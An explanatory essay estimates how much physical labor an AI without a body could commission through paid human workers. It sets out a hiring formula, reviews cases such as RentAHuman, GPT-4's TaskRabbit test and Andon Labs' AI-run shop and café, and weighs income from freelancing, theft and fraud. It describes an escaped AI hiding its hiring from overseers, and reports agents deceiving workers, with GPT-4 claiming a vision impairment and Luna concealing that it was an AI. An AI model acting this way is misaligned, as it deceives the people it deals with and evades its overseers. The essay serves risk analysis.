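# How Much Physical Labor Could a Disembodied AI Commission and Direct?

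## What is being estimated, and why does the answer matter?

A disembodied AI is an AI system that acts through computer networks and has no robots or other machinery of its own. It can write, trade, place orders and send messages, but it cannot do physical work itself. Many people will do that work for a stranger who pays. How much physical work the system could get done this way depends on how much money it has, what an hour of someone's time costs, how many people would take the job, and how many of them it could keep usefully busy.

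Interest in this question comes from a dispute over whether an AI without a body could be dangerous on a large scale. According to the news site Semafor, people worried about AI safety have long warned that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) could threaten humanity's existence by paying humans to work for them. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI on the internet could get outside help by paying, tricking or blackmailing people, or simply by asking, much as some crime bosses ran their empires from prison. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming superhuman intelligence. It imagines a huge and growing population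 of highly skilled people on another planet who set out to bring down civilization using only the internet, and argues that a large population of disembodied AIs, able to earn money and recruit human allies, deserves the same worry. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) notes that a hired person would give an AI the ability to drive, move objects and deal with others face to face, as well as access to the five senses, since a worker can report whether food smells bad.

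These arguments establish that the channel exists, but not how much labor an AI could direct through it. Skeptics reply that labor hired over the internet would be too scarce, slow and unreliable to give an AI decisive power, meaning enough power to prevail over all opponents and keep control afterwards. Some of the best support for that reply comes from *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, in which Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, disagree about when AI systems could keep themselves running with no human labor at all. Lee argues that anything in the physical world takes far longer than software people expect, that much of what skilled workers know has never reached a textbook, and that people would probably refuse to live under an AI's minute-by-minute orders. Cotra answers some of these points. She also says, in a remark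 directly relevant to hired labor, that for anyone thinking about threats it matters a great deal whether an AI needs a million humans, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because at the low end a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

An estimate is useful even if it is only accurate to within a factor of ten. If an AI could buy nearly as much labor as it would need to gain decisive power, the clumsiness of present-day robots does not protect us. If it could buy only a thousandth of that labor, the things to watch are robots, factories and the institutions that might openly give an AI a workforce.

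### Why an AI system would need people

The usual explanation for the lack of robots is Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning has proved easier to automate than perception and movement. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about. His explanation was that the sensory and motor parts of the brain evolved over a billion years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because humans have not yet mastered it.

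Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, addresses a weak point in this account. The human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, while the brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, so genes cannot specify each connection. Evolution can have shaped only the brain's general design and learning method, and each brain learns the rest within a lifetime. That design should be excellent for skills that are both very old and very valuable for survival, such as grasping and walking, but not for algebra. Erdil argues that the hard skills look easy because people judge difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the average one, and nearly everyone picks up a cup about equally well. On this reasoning, mechanics, plumbers and surgeons should resist automation longer than programmers. Large parts of senior management should be automated early, since humans are new to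 running big organizations and vary enormously in how well they do it. That would produce the kind of system described in the claim about hired labor, an AI that manages well but has no hands.

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that nobody has tested the paradox and that the evidence cited for it comes from a biased sample. Researchers pay attention to tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, and ignore the many tasks that are easy for both (tic-tac-toe) or hard for both (picking hit songs in advance). Leaving those out creates an inverse relation between human and machine difficulty in the tasks that remain. The essay also argues that the paradox is an unreliable guide to future progress in both reasoning and robotics. Reasoning in open-ended settings, such as law or running a company, may stay hard for AI, which would make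 the AI manager less capable than Erdil's argument implies. Robotics could have a sudden breakthrough, as computer vision did around 2012.

The abilities of today's robots are uneven. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked two leading engineers whether their flagship humanoids could manage any staircase or doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, also did not think the problem was totally solved. Humanoids struggle because current methods teach a robot to move its limbs from one position to another, while tasks such as opening a bottle also require a sense of how hard to push. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, blames the training data, because videos of human hands at work don't record touch or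 force. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a humanoid ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds, but quotes the co-founder of a robotics company saying that picking up a Coke can is still very difficult for a robot.

Other reporting is more hopeful. *Humanoid robots are coming*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the top robot hands now match human dexterity, and that OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for robotics, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge once it had control of a robotic arm. It adds that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, let alone in a greasy kitchen. These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Russ Tedrake of MIT told Quanta Magazine that existing hardware is "incredibly capable" when a human operates it remotely, which suggests that the main thing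 missing is control. Better software could supply that, perhaps quickly. For now, and for an unknown number of years to come, an AI system that needs a shelf put up in an ordinary building has to find a person to do it.

### Commissioning and directing

Commissioning means paying for a result. The AI describes what it needs, the worker decides how to do it, and the AI checks the outcome. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people, works largely like this. *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*, from the French technology site Clubic, reports that a listing can require a photo or video as proof of the finished job.

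Directing means guiding the work while the worker does it. Cotra describes the extreme form, in which unskilled people wear head cameras and earpieces, and an AI tells them what to do at each moment. Lee accepts that this could work in principle well before robots can replace people, as long as the workers are willing.

Commissioning takes more money per hour, and directing takes more of the AI's attention. An electrician who takes a commission has years of training, which the AI pays for in the hourly rate. The job then takes up little of the AI's attention, though the AI must know what to ask for and must judge from a photograph whether the wiring behind the plaster is sound. A worker under the AI's direction may never have touched a fuse box. That widens the pool of possible workers and lowers the rate, but the AI has to follow the work hour by hour, and any mistake in its instructions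 ends up in the wiring. Lee's point about unwritten knowledge applies mainly to directing, because an AI can pass on only what it knows. Most real jobs would mix the two, for example with a foreman on commission and a few laborers under direction.

### Three cases

The answer changes greatly with who knows about the hiring and who has agreed to it.

An escaped AI runs and hires people without the knowledge of its developer or anyone else responsible for it. For example, a copy of a model on rented servers might earn a little money online and pay a courier to collect a secondhand computer from a seller and leave it in a storage unit. The courier sees an ordinary errand, but no person is behind the account. The AI has to find its own money and keep the arrangement hidden.

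A concealing AI hires people as part of a job that someone gave it, but hides what the work is for. Suppose a restaurant owner puts an AI in charge of promotion, and the AI pays twenty people to stand in line outside at lunchtime, telling them they are taking part in a survey about waiting times. The AI is spending the owner's money, and the payments look like normal business. Krook describes a chain in which a user gives a task to an agent and the agent gives tasks to workers, which diffuses responsibility. Workers do accept jobs without knowing their purpose. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, found a RentAHuman listing that offered €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Somebody did the job, although the listing gave no reason for it. Nothing suggests a scheme behind that listing, and AI systems may have had no part in it, since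 hiring by agents is mostly symbolic so far and humans post most of the site's jobs.

An authorized AI openly directs workers with the consent of the owners and the state. Semafor mentions an agent that, while helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. Clubic reports that under RentAHuman's terms, the client behind an agent remains responsible for what it does and must pay the people it hires. The same arrangement could in time cover a warehouse or a construction program. But consent does not prove that the AI has good intentions. In one Cold Takes scenario, AI systems with hostile aims mostly behave well for years, while companies and governments voluntarily give them a larger and larger role.

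### The formula

The number of workers that an AI can employ at once, N, is the smallest of three limits:

N = min(aM / (2,000p), R, S)

The symbols stand for the following.

- M is the money the AI has to spend per year, whether it earns that money, takes it or receives it from an owner.
- a is the share of M left for wages after materials and equipment. Street sweeping needs brooms, so a is high. Building a factory needs steel and machine tools, and a is much lower.
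- p is the full cost of one paid hour: the wage, plus platform fees, taxes, insurance and whatever premium a strange or unpleasant job requires.
- R is the number of workers the AI can reach, meaning people who would see the offer, could do the work and would say yes.
- S is supervision capacity, the number of workers the AI can instruct, check and correct at the same time.

A full-time worker is paid for 2,000 hours a year, about forty hours a week for fifty weeks, and so costs 2,000p a year. Dividing the wage budget aM by 2,000p gives the number of full-time workers the money would support. N counts full-time places, so R must be in full-time terms too, with ten people who each work 200 hours a year counted as one.

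The "min" is the most important part of the expression because it means that the lowest limit in a given case, the binding limit, sets the result, and raising either of the others changes nothing. The binding limit also shows where a safeguard would work. If money binds, controls on payments and theft directly reduce the workforce; if reach binds, hiring platforms and their identity checks matter more. The expression also covers people who would help for nothing, out of sympathy or conviction. Their p is close to zero, so money stops being a constraint, but the AI must still find them and tell them what to do.

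Employing people is not the same as getting work out of them, and two more factors make the correction:

Output = N × y × d

Yield, y, is the share of paid hours that produce accepted work, after travel, waiting, no-shows and failed tasks. The direction factor, d, is a worker's output per useful hour under AI direction, divided by the same worker's output per useful hour under competent local management. It is below 1 if remote instructions are clumsy and above 1 if the AI manages better than a competent local manager. The result is in ordinary worker-years per year, so readers can compare it with the labor that known projects took.

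In an invented example, a human contractor has $1 million a year and spends half of it on wages. Each worker costs her $25 an hour in total, or $50,000 a year, so she can afford $500,000 / $50,000 = 10 workers. Plenty of people want the job, but she can keep track of only 6, so N is 6. If half of the paid hours yield accepted work, and workers following her remote instructions produce 80% of normal output in those hours, she gets 6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 ordinary worker-years per year. Doubling her budget would not change this, but doubling the number of people she can supervise would raise N to 10, where money becomes the limit, and output to 4 worker-years.

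This output is a yearly rate, so the total depends on how many years the operation lasts. For an AI that has to hide, the risk of discovery limits that time. The exposure rate, h, is the chance per worker per year that hiring that worker leads to discovery, for example because the worker talks, a bank queries a payment, or a neighbor calls the police. A larger hidden workforce produces more per year but, because h applies to each worker, also tends to be discovered sooner. Ten part-timers hired in place of one full-time employee may carry more risk than that employee would, because each of them might wonder what the job is for. An authorized AI does not have to hide, and its operation lasts as long as the owners and the state consent.

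## What has happened so far when AI systems hired people?

A few companies have let an AI system hire people as an experiment, and one marketplace, RentAHuman, exists for AI systems to do so. In all the experiments, a human supplied the money. On RentAHuman, it is often impossible to know whether a person or an AI is hiring.

### RentAHuman

RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, is a crypto engineer who had AI agents write much of the platform's code, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*. Workers create a profile with their skills, location and hourly rate. A client posts a task with a price and the number of openings, and the platform holds the payment until the client approves the work. People can post tasks on the website, and software can post them through an API (an interface for programs) or the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside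 tools.

Workers signed up much faster than employers did. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported Liteplo's claim of 10,000 users within 48 hours, but suspected that the whole thing was a gimmick. Soon afterwards RentAHuman displayed 164,457 workers and 81 AI agents, or about 2,000 workers per agent. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gave the number of workers as 776,000 by July, and RentAHuman's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, later put it above 787,000. These are all the company's own figures. Signing up doesn't commit anyone to work (the JURIST commentator did it mostly out of curiosity), and the front page doesn't give the number of jobs filled or completed.

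Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) published the first outside count of the jobs in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. On February 20 they downloaded all 303 publicly visible listings from the platform's first two weeks. The listings offered 12,049 places in total, but that number greatly exaggerates the amount of work, because a single listing might offer 500 people $1 each to follow a social media account. The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings paid less than $10.

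Only 14 listings required someone to be physically present at a particular place. The paper gives this as 8.3%, which matches 14 out of the 168 listings still open on the day. Out of all 303 listings, it would be 4.6%. If the percentage is based on the open listings, the count may leave out on-site jobs that clients had already closed.

About a third of the listings (99) came through the API or the Model Context Protocol. The share posted by AI agents could be lower, because a person can use an API key or may approve each step an agent takes, or higher, because an agent operating an ordinary web browser looks like a human client. Mehta and Deshkumar did find signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. Some listings gave workers a web address for their results that points to whatever computer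 opens it, so the answers could not have reached the client that way.

The jobs that looked most like an agent's own idea were small. An account named Clawdia posted a job for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another account offered $90 for a robot shell design, explaining "I need a body", and received 31 applications. After launch week, the share of listings from software channels fell to about a quarter.

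The paper's figures conflict on how many people got a job. One table puts the share of places filled at 0.8%, which would be about 96 places. The text gives 295 filled places, which would be 2.4%, but it also gives 295 as the number of listings filled or partly filled, which cannot be right if 168 were still open. The text reports 50,953 applications and the table 29,953. The lower number equals the sum of the table's rows, and the gap is exactly 21,000, so the higher one may be a typing error. On any combination of these figures, people sent between 100 and 530 applications for each filled place.

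If each of the 295 filled places had meant a full hour of work, the platform would have produced 295 hours in a fortnight. That is about 0.15 worker-years, or a rate of roughly four worker-years per year. The real amount was probably lower, because about two-thirds of the filled places belonged to nine listings, mostly social media campaigns, where a job takes minutes. Clients who posted through the website filled a larger share of their places (1.1%) than those who used the API (0.4%) or the Model Context Protocol (0.3%).

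Some work may have gone unrecorded. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that clients asked applicants to do the task as part of applying, then never accepted or paid them. One of the two applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot and never heard that he had the job. One trial is weak evidence that the practice is widespread, and some clients may have closed listings they no longer needed. But *Is RentAHuman the Future of Labor?*, from Banyan Hill's investors' newsletter, says that a WIRED reporter also applied for several tasks and earned nothing. Clients who get free work this way probably can't expect the same people to come back.

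Mehta and Deshkumar also sorted the listings by purpose and found several kinds of fraud. They saw no sign of moderation, although simple screening rules they tried would have caught the crudest cases.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, made a second count from a May 31 snapshot of 981 records, all but one from RentAHuman. About a fifth were promotions, offers of services or posts that asked nobody to do anything. Of the remaining 779 tasks, 378 (48.5%) required physical action. This share differs from February's partly because YeckehZaare counted any action in the physical world, not only work at a specified address. Many listings also asked for photos, identity details or other proof, which somebody or something then has to check.

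By the time of the snapshot, clients had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings. YeckehZaare treats these as advertised requests, not failed jobs, because the public data don't show why clients cancelled. The paper also reports that 404 listings showed any applications, but it states no connection between the two counts. Nearly half of the listings therefore showed no applications, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that 700,000 people were waiting for work. Price, location and how long a listing stayed open could all have affected the number of applications.

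In the platform's records, 676 tasks were labeled "human", 31 were labeled "other" and 72 had a label naming an agent or bot. Those 72 tasks came from only 20 display names. Three-quarters of them required physical action, compared with 45% of the human-labeled tasks, as one would expect if agents did their own computer work and hired people for the rest. YeckehZaare calls the difference a hypothesis, because the agent-labeled tasks came from so few clients and 30 of the 72 were research fieldwork.

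Nobody has verified these labels. In February the platform's records marked 300 of 303 listings as human, including every one that came through a software channel. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé in October 2026 that humans post most of the jobs, but he was relying on how users identify themselves. A rough guess is that software posts between a tenth and a third of the listings, and that a person has decided the purpose of most of those.

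That October somebody earned $70 by standing in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The client was actually a Hungarian artist named Peter Weiler, who wanted to try the site.

RentAHuman's competitors are even smaller. When YeckehZaare checked again in August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

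The best-known case is older than these marketplaces. In tests published in 2023 with the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR) told the model to survive and spread by itself. It then gave the model the narrower task of hiring a human to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep software out.

The researchers did nearly all of the setup for GPT-4. They supplied an account on TaskRabbit (a site for hiring people to do odd jobs), a false name, a phone number, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked on its behalf and sent it a written description of each page.

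Within those limits, GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account in less than twenty minutes. Logging in required solving another puzzle. GPT-4 planned to pass this to a copy of itself, but a researcher replaced that plan with a reminder that the worker could solve it. The worker did, and then asked, laughing, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved a second puzzle, but it expired before GPT-4 had left a five-star review and a tip and returned to the login page. The researchers stopped there. The attempt had cost $28.64, and GPT-4 had not gained access to the account.

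The work was all on a computer, and models from 2023 are a poor guide to what later ones can do. The worker's behavior is more informative. He suspected he was talking to a machine, but accepted a weak explanation and carried on with the job.

### Andon Labs: a gym, a shop and a café

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see how they behave. The first to hire a person was its office agent, Bengt. The company had given Bengt a computer with full internet access, a phone and a camera, and then asked it to get a gym assembled. The company's account, *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, says that Bengt found a worker online, phoned him with instructions, watched him through the camera and paid him ten times the minimum wage. Bengt did not mention that it was an AI or that it was watching. The worker had guessed that it was an AI because the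 caller "sounded like a bot", and he had no complaints.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to directing, but it involved one person doing one job at a generous rate. At ten times the minimum wage, an AI would get a tenth of the labor that the same money could buy at the minimum.

The company's San Francisco shop, Andon Market, went further. The company's founders signed a three-year lease and told another agent, Luna, what to do, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers. The workers accepted an AI manager, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026).

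Luna chose not to tell some candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the company's launch post. It also got schedules wrong and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, also reports that Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. An AI wrote that summary, so it deserves some caution.

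Luna's most telling mistake was failing to follow up. It wrote the shop's attendance policy but gave no warning to an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, reports that Luna acted only after a human staffer asked it to look into the lateness. The shop had two full-time workers, so the mistake wasn't caused by having too many people to track.

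In Stockholm a third agent, Mona, has run a café since mid-April 2026. Euronews (2026) reports, based on Andon Labs' account, that Mona obtained the permits, designed the menu, found suppliers and hired the baristas after advertising on Indeed and LinkedIn. The hiring went better than the purchasing. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf labeled "Hall of Shame". Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the café took in a little over $5,700 in its first weeks and had less than $5,000 of its starting budget left. Andon Labs funded the wages, and the café was not on course to earn that money back.

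The baristas also caught their manager's errors, which nobody had planned for. Trained staff on site can do this, but a stranger hired for a single errand often can't, because he doesn't know what the result is for.

For events, the only example is the beer delivery that Semafor mentions, and there the agent was only helping to run the convention.

### A study with 288 participants

The case in which an AI system hired the most people comes from research. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents, built by the Australian company Explore Science, that carries out psychology studies from hypothesis to finished paper. The system recruited 288 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in online studies for pay. The participants received about $4,500 in total, or roughly $16 each. Running the AI system cost about $114 per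 study, so the people cost around forty times as much as the AI.

The system chose the question, calculated how many participants it needed, set the recruitment criteria and wrote the code that created a draft study on Prolific. Humans supplied the memory and mental rotation tests and obtained approval from an ethics committee. They also checked the draft and launched it by hand, although the system could have launched it with a single command. Two experimenters monitored messages from participants throughout. Most of the people who wrote the paper work for the company that owns the system.

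Of the 288 people, 277 (96%) produced usable data, a far higher rate than RentAHuman's figures suggest. Conditions were close to ideal because everyone did the same task at their own computer, software recorded every answer, and Prolific already had a pool of people used to this kind of work. Nobody had to travel, use judgment or handle anything. The study shows that an AI system can engage hundreds of people at once when the job needs almost no individual instruction, but physical work usually needs more.

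### Willing workers and weak demand

Finding people willing to work for an AI seems to be the easy part, at least for short and harmless jobs. On RentAHuman, many people applied with no reliable way to know whether the client was human. The gym worker knew the client was an AI and the TaskRabbit worker suspected it, but both did what they were asked.

The number of profiles is nevertheless a bad estimate of R, the number of workers an AI can reach. Some people signed up out of curiosity, and the profiles are spread over more than 100 countries. If 787,000 profiles were divided evenly among 100 countries, each would have fewer than 8,000, and a client who needs an electrician in Leeds on Tuesday might find nobody. Nearly half of the May listings received no applications, which also suggests that the number of profiles overstates R. The shop and the café are almost the only evidence about longer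 jobs, and workers there had a real company to hold responsible. An escaped AI would have to invent such a company.

Demand from AI systems themselves is tiny so far. Early figures showed about 80 agents on RentAHuman, and in May, 20 display names accounted for everything with an agent or bot label. These figures don't measure what an AI could do, because today's agents mostly carry out errands for their owners, and an owner who wants a shelf put up can call a carpenter. An AI with purposes of its own, or one in charge of a large project, would have more reason to hire. The few hundred places filled in February 2026 are therefore closer to the minimum an AI could fill than to the maximum, since money, reach and supervision did not limit the number.

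The cases provide little evidence about whether an AI could find the money without help. They provide more about supervision, but the results are mixed. Software managed 288 people doing one identical task, while an agent with two full-time employees failed to notice, or at least to act on, someone who was late three times out of four. The shop and café agents ran on 2026 models, so outdated technology doesn't explain the failure, but better models or a simple automatic check of the time clock might fix it. These agents were much better at recruiting people than at remembering to check on them.

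## How much money could an AI earn or take?

An escaped AI's yearly spending money, M, is what it can earn or steal minus the cost of the servers it runs on. For a concealing or authorized AI, M is whatever the owner allows. An escaped AI's earning power is easier to measure than its ability to steal, and has grown quickly.

### Paid remote work

The Remote Labor Index is a test of AI agents on 240 freelance jobs that clients had already paid people to do through Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it. The jobs include logos, sound effects, data analysis and architectural drawings. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they were worth $143,991 in total, or about $600 each, although the median job paid $200 and took a person 11.5 hours. Human experts compare the agent's work with the freelancer's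 and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent passed on 2.5% of the jobs. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In the November 10 ranking, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, a Dutch news article. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%. The best score doubled about four times in thirteen months, a pace that can't last much longer because the score can't go above 100%.

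As a rough estimate, if an agent succeeds at 41.3% of jobs and its success doesn't depend on price, an average attempt brings in 0.413 × $600, or about $248. In July the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each job. If Fable 5.2 spent that much, it would have about $100 left per attempt. A profit of $1 million would then take about 10,000 attempts a year, or 28 a day. Small jobs would lose money, since a $200 job brings in an average of $83, less than the $150 spent.

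Software that can run many copies of itself could easily handle twenty-eight jobs a day, but finding the clients would be harder. In the test, every job came with a written brief and all the files needed, and Scale AI left out work that involves dealing with clients. The agents do best at logos, short audio jobs, reports and looking up data, and these may pay less than the average job.

An AI freelancer would also have trouble knowing which work to send. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human experts and tuned it on older models. The judge rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work acceptable, while the human experts accepted 6.25%. An escaped AI with similar judgment would deliver a lot of bad work and collect bad reviews. Real clients often allow a second try, which the test doesn't, so its pass rate with them could be higher.

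Tests on office work give similar results. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the best two models averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. A month later, Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Brand and Burnham had already warned in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that tests like the Remote Labor Index use well-defined, self-contained tasks, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs. But an escaped AI wouldn't need to do a whole job, because it could choose only the tasks it does well.

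### Running a business

Unlike a freelancer, who needs a new client for each job, a business can keep selling the same thing. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with Project Vend, a small shop in its San Francisco office run by a version of its Claude model. The shop lost money in the first phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the AI ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, told customers for a while to pay into an account that did not exist, and let employees talk it into selling them metal cubes at a loss. The shop made a profit in the second phase, with better models and tools, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained.

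Simulations allow longer tests. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Its score is the money it holds at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI. In a version where three models competed on the same street, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Even if a real machine earned that much, an AI would need about ninety of them to make $1 million a year, and somebody would have to restock them. Andon Labs, which created the test, also has real machines in company offices. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) notes that Andon Labs staff will restock machines for the agents for a fee.

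Newer models attempt more ambitious projects. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Fable 5.2 for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take the owner no more than twenty minutes a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before the bidding opened. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Building all this from one request is impressive, but the income depends on salespeople subscribing.

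All of these businesses had a human owner with a bank account and a legal identity, and the Stockholm café was still not on course to cover its costs. An escaped AI would have to operate without these.

### Competing with licensed copies

An escaped AI is a copy of a model its developer sells, or of a very similar one. Anyone who wants to hire an AI can do so legally, without the risk that it will vanish, which limits what an escaped AI can charge customers who know what it is. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI's best model in September as an AI engineer that anyone could hire for less than $6 an hour. At $6 an hour, a copy working every hour of the year would earn about $52,600, before paying for hardware.

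The ceiling is also falling. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, which matched GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of abilities at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the costs as $6.24 per task for GPT-6 Astra and $1.01 for Sol. Sol came out eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. An AI that escaped in September and charged the market price would have lost most of its income by the end of November, unless it could improve itself or find a newer model to run.

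It could do better by posing as a human freelancer and charging human prices. But many human freelancers already use AI and compete on the same terms. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that 76% of freelancers on Fiverr, another freelance site, use AI tools. On Upwork, contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, while the average income per contract fell 13%. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarizes a study of 2.26 million Upwork contracts by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA. They found that demand for the kinds of work most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out. Education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and the hourly rate became a better one. This makes it easier for newcomers to find work, but only if they charge low rates.

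Better-paid work is becoming harder for an escaped AI to get. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Clients spending that much usually want to know who they are dealing with. IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) reports that small one-off jobs are disappearing and that work is shifting to people clients already trust. It also reports that Google, Cisco and McKinsey have brought back in-person interviews because candidates used AI to cheat or impersonate others.

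In 2024 a United Nations panel of experts estimated that North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities, earn $250 million to $600 million a year for their government. The operation relies on thousands of people, including helpers in other countries, so it is stronger evidence of weak identity checks than of what software could do alone.

The size of the market also limits what an AI could earn. Clients spent $966 million through Upwork in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT Business Net. At that rate they spend about $3.9 billion a year, of which only about $330 million is for AI-related work. An AI earning $1 million a year would be too small to notice in this market, but one earning $100 million would have 2.6% of it, spread over a very large number of accounts.

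AI companies earn far more. By the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had annualized revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. Their models do much of the work that customers pay for, but the money goes to accounts that people control, and the companies spend a large part of it on chips and data centers. This revenue is a guide to what AI labor can earn with contracts, support staff and a trusted name behind it, none of which an escaped AI has.

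### How much thieves take, and how much they can spend

Theft has no such price ceiling. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency thefts in 2025. About $1.5 billion of that came from the February theft from the exchange Bybit, the largest on record. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft, and Chainalysis attributes about $2 billion of the year's total to that country, which leaves about $1.4 billion for all other thieves.

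Fraud brings in more money in total. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024. Actual losses are higher because many victims never report them, but thousands of separate groups share the money.

Quick reporting saves some stolen money. In 2024 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop payments worth about $848 million and froze about $562 million, or two-thirds. That was only a little over 3% of all losses reported that year, since most cases never reached the team in time. The frozen share is similarly small in large cryptocurrency thefts. Two months after the Bybit theft, the exchange's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that just under 4% of the money was frozen, about 28% could no longer be traced, and the rest was still traceable.

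Thieves may end up with much less to spend than they steal, even when the authorities freeze almost nothing. Traceable money is risky to use and may sit untouched for years, and people who help a thief use it take a share. Victims' losses can also include money the thief never received, such as the cost of repairs. Stolen money is also hard to use for wages, because workers want ordinary money on time, and each of the many payments leaves a record that could lead to discovery. Nobody knows what share of stolen money an AI could turn into wages, but a tenth to a half seems a reasonable guess. The low end is more likely for very large thefts that investigators are watching.

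M is also a yearly figure, but a big theft may happen only once. If an AI stole $1 billion and could use a fifth of it, spread evenly over four years, it would have $50 million a year.

### Would an AI steal as well as a criminal state?

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a 2024 analysis by METR, examines whether AI agents could spread and support themselves without human control. In its main example, METR estimated that agents taking 5% of the proceeds of one common fraud against businesses would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents growing to thousands or even millions of copies, each doing as much as a person.

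The 5% is a generous assumption. The FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in losses to that fraud in 2024, and 5% of this is $140 million, so METR's figure relies on losses that were never reported to the FBI. Criminal groups can use the same AI models and would compete for the same victims, while banks and companies use AI to defend themselves. As a result, an agent that would have been exceptional in 2024 may be ordinary by the time it escapes.

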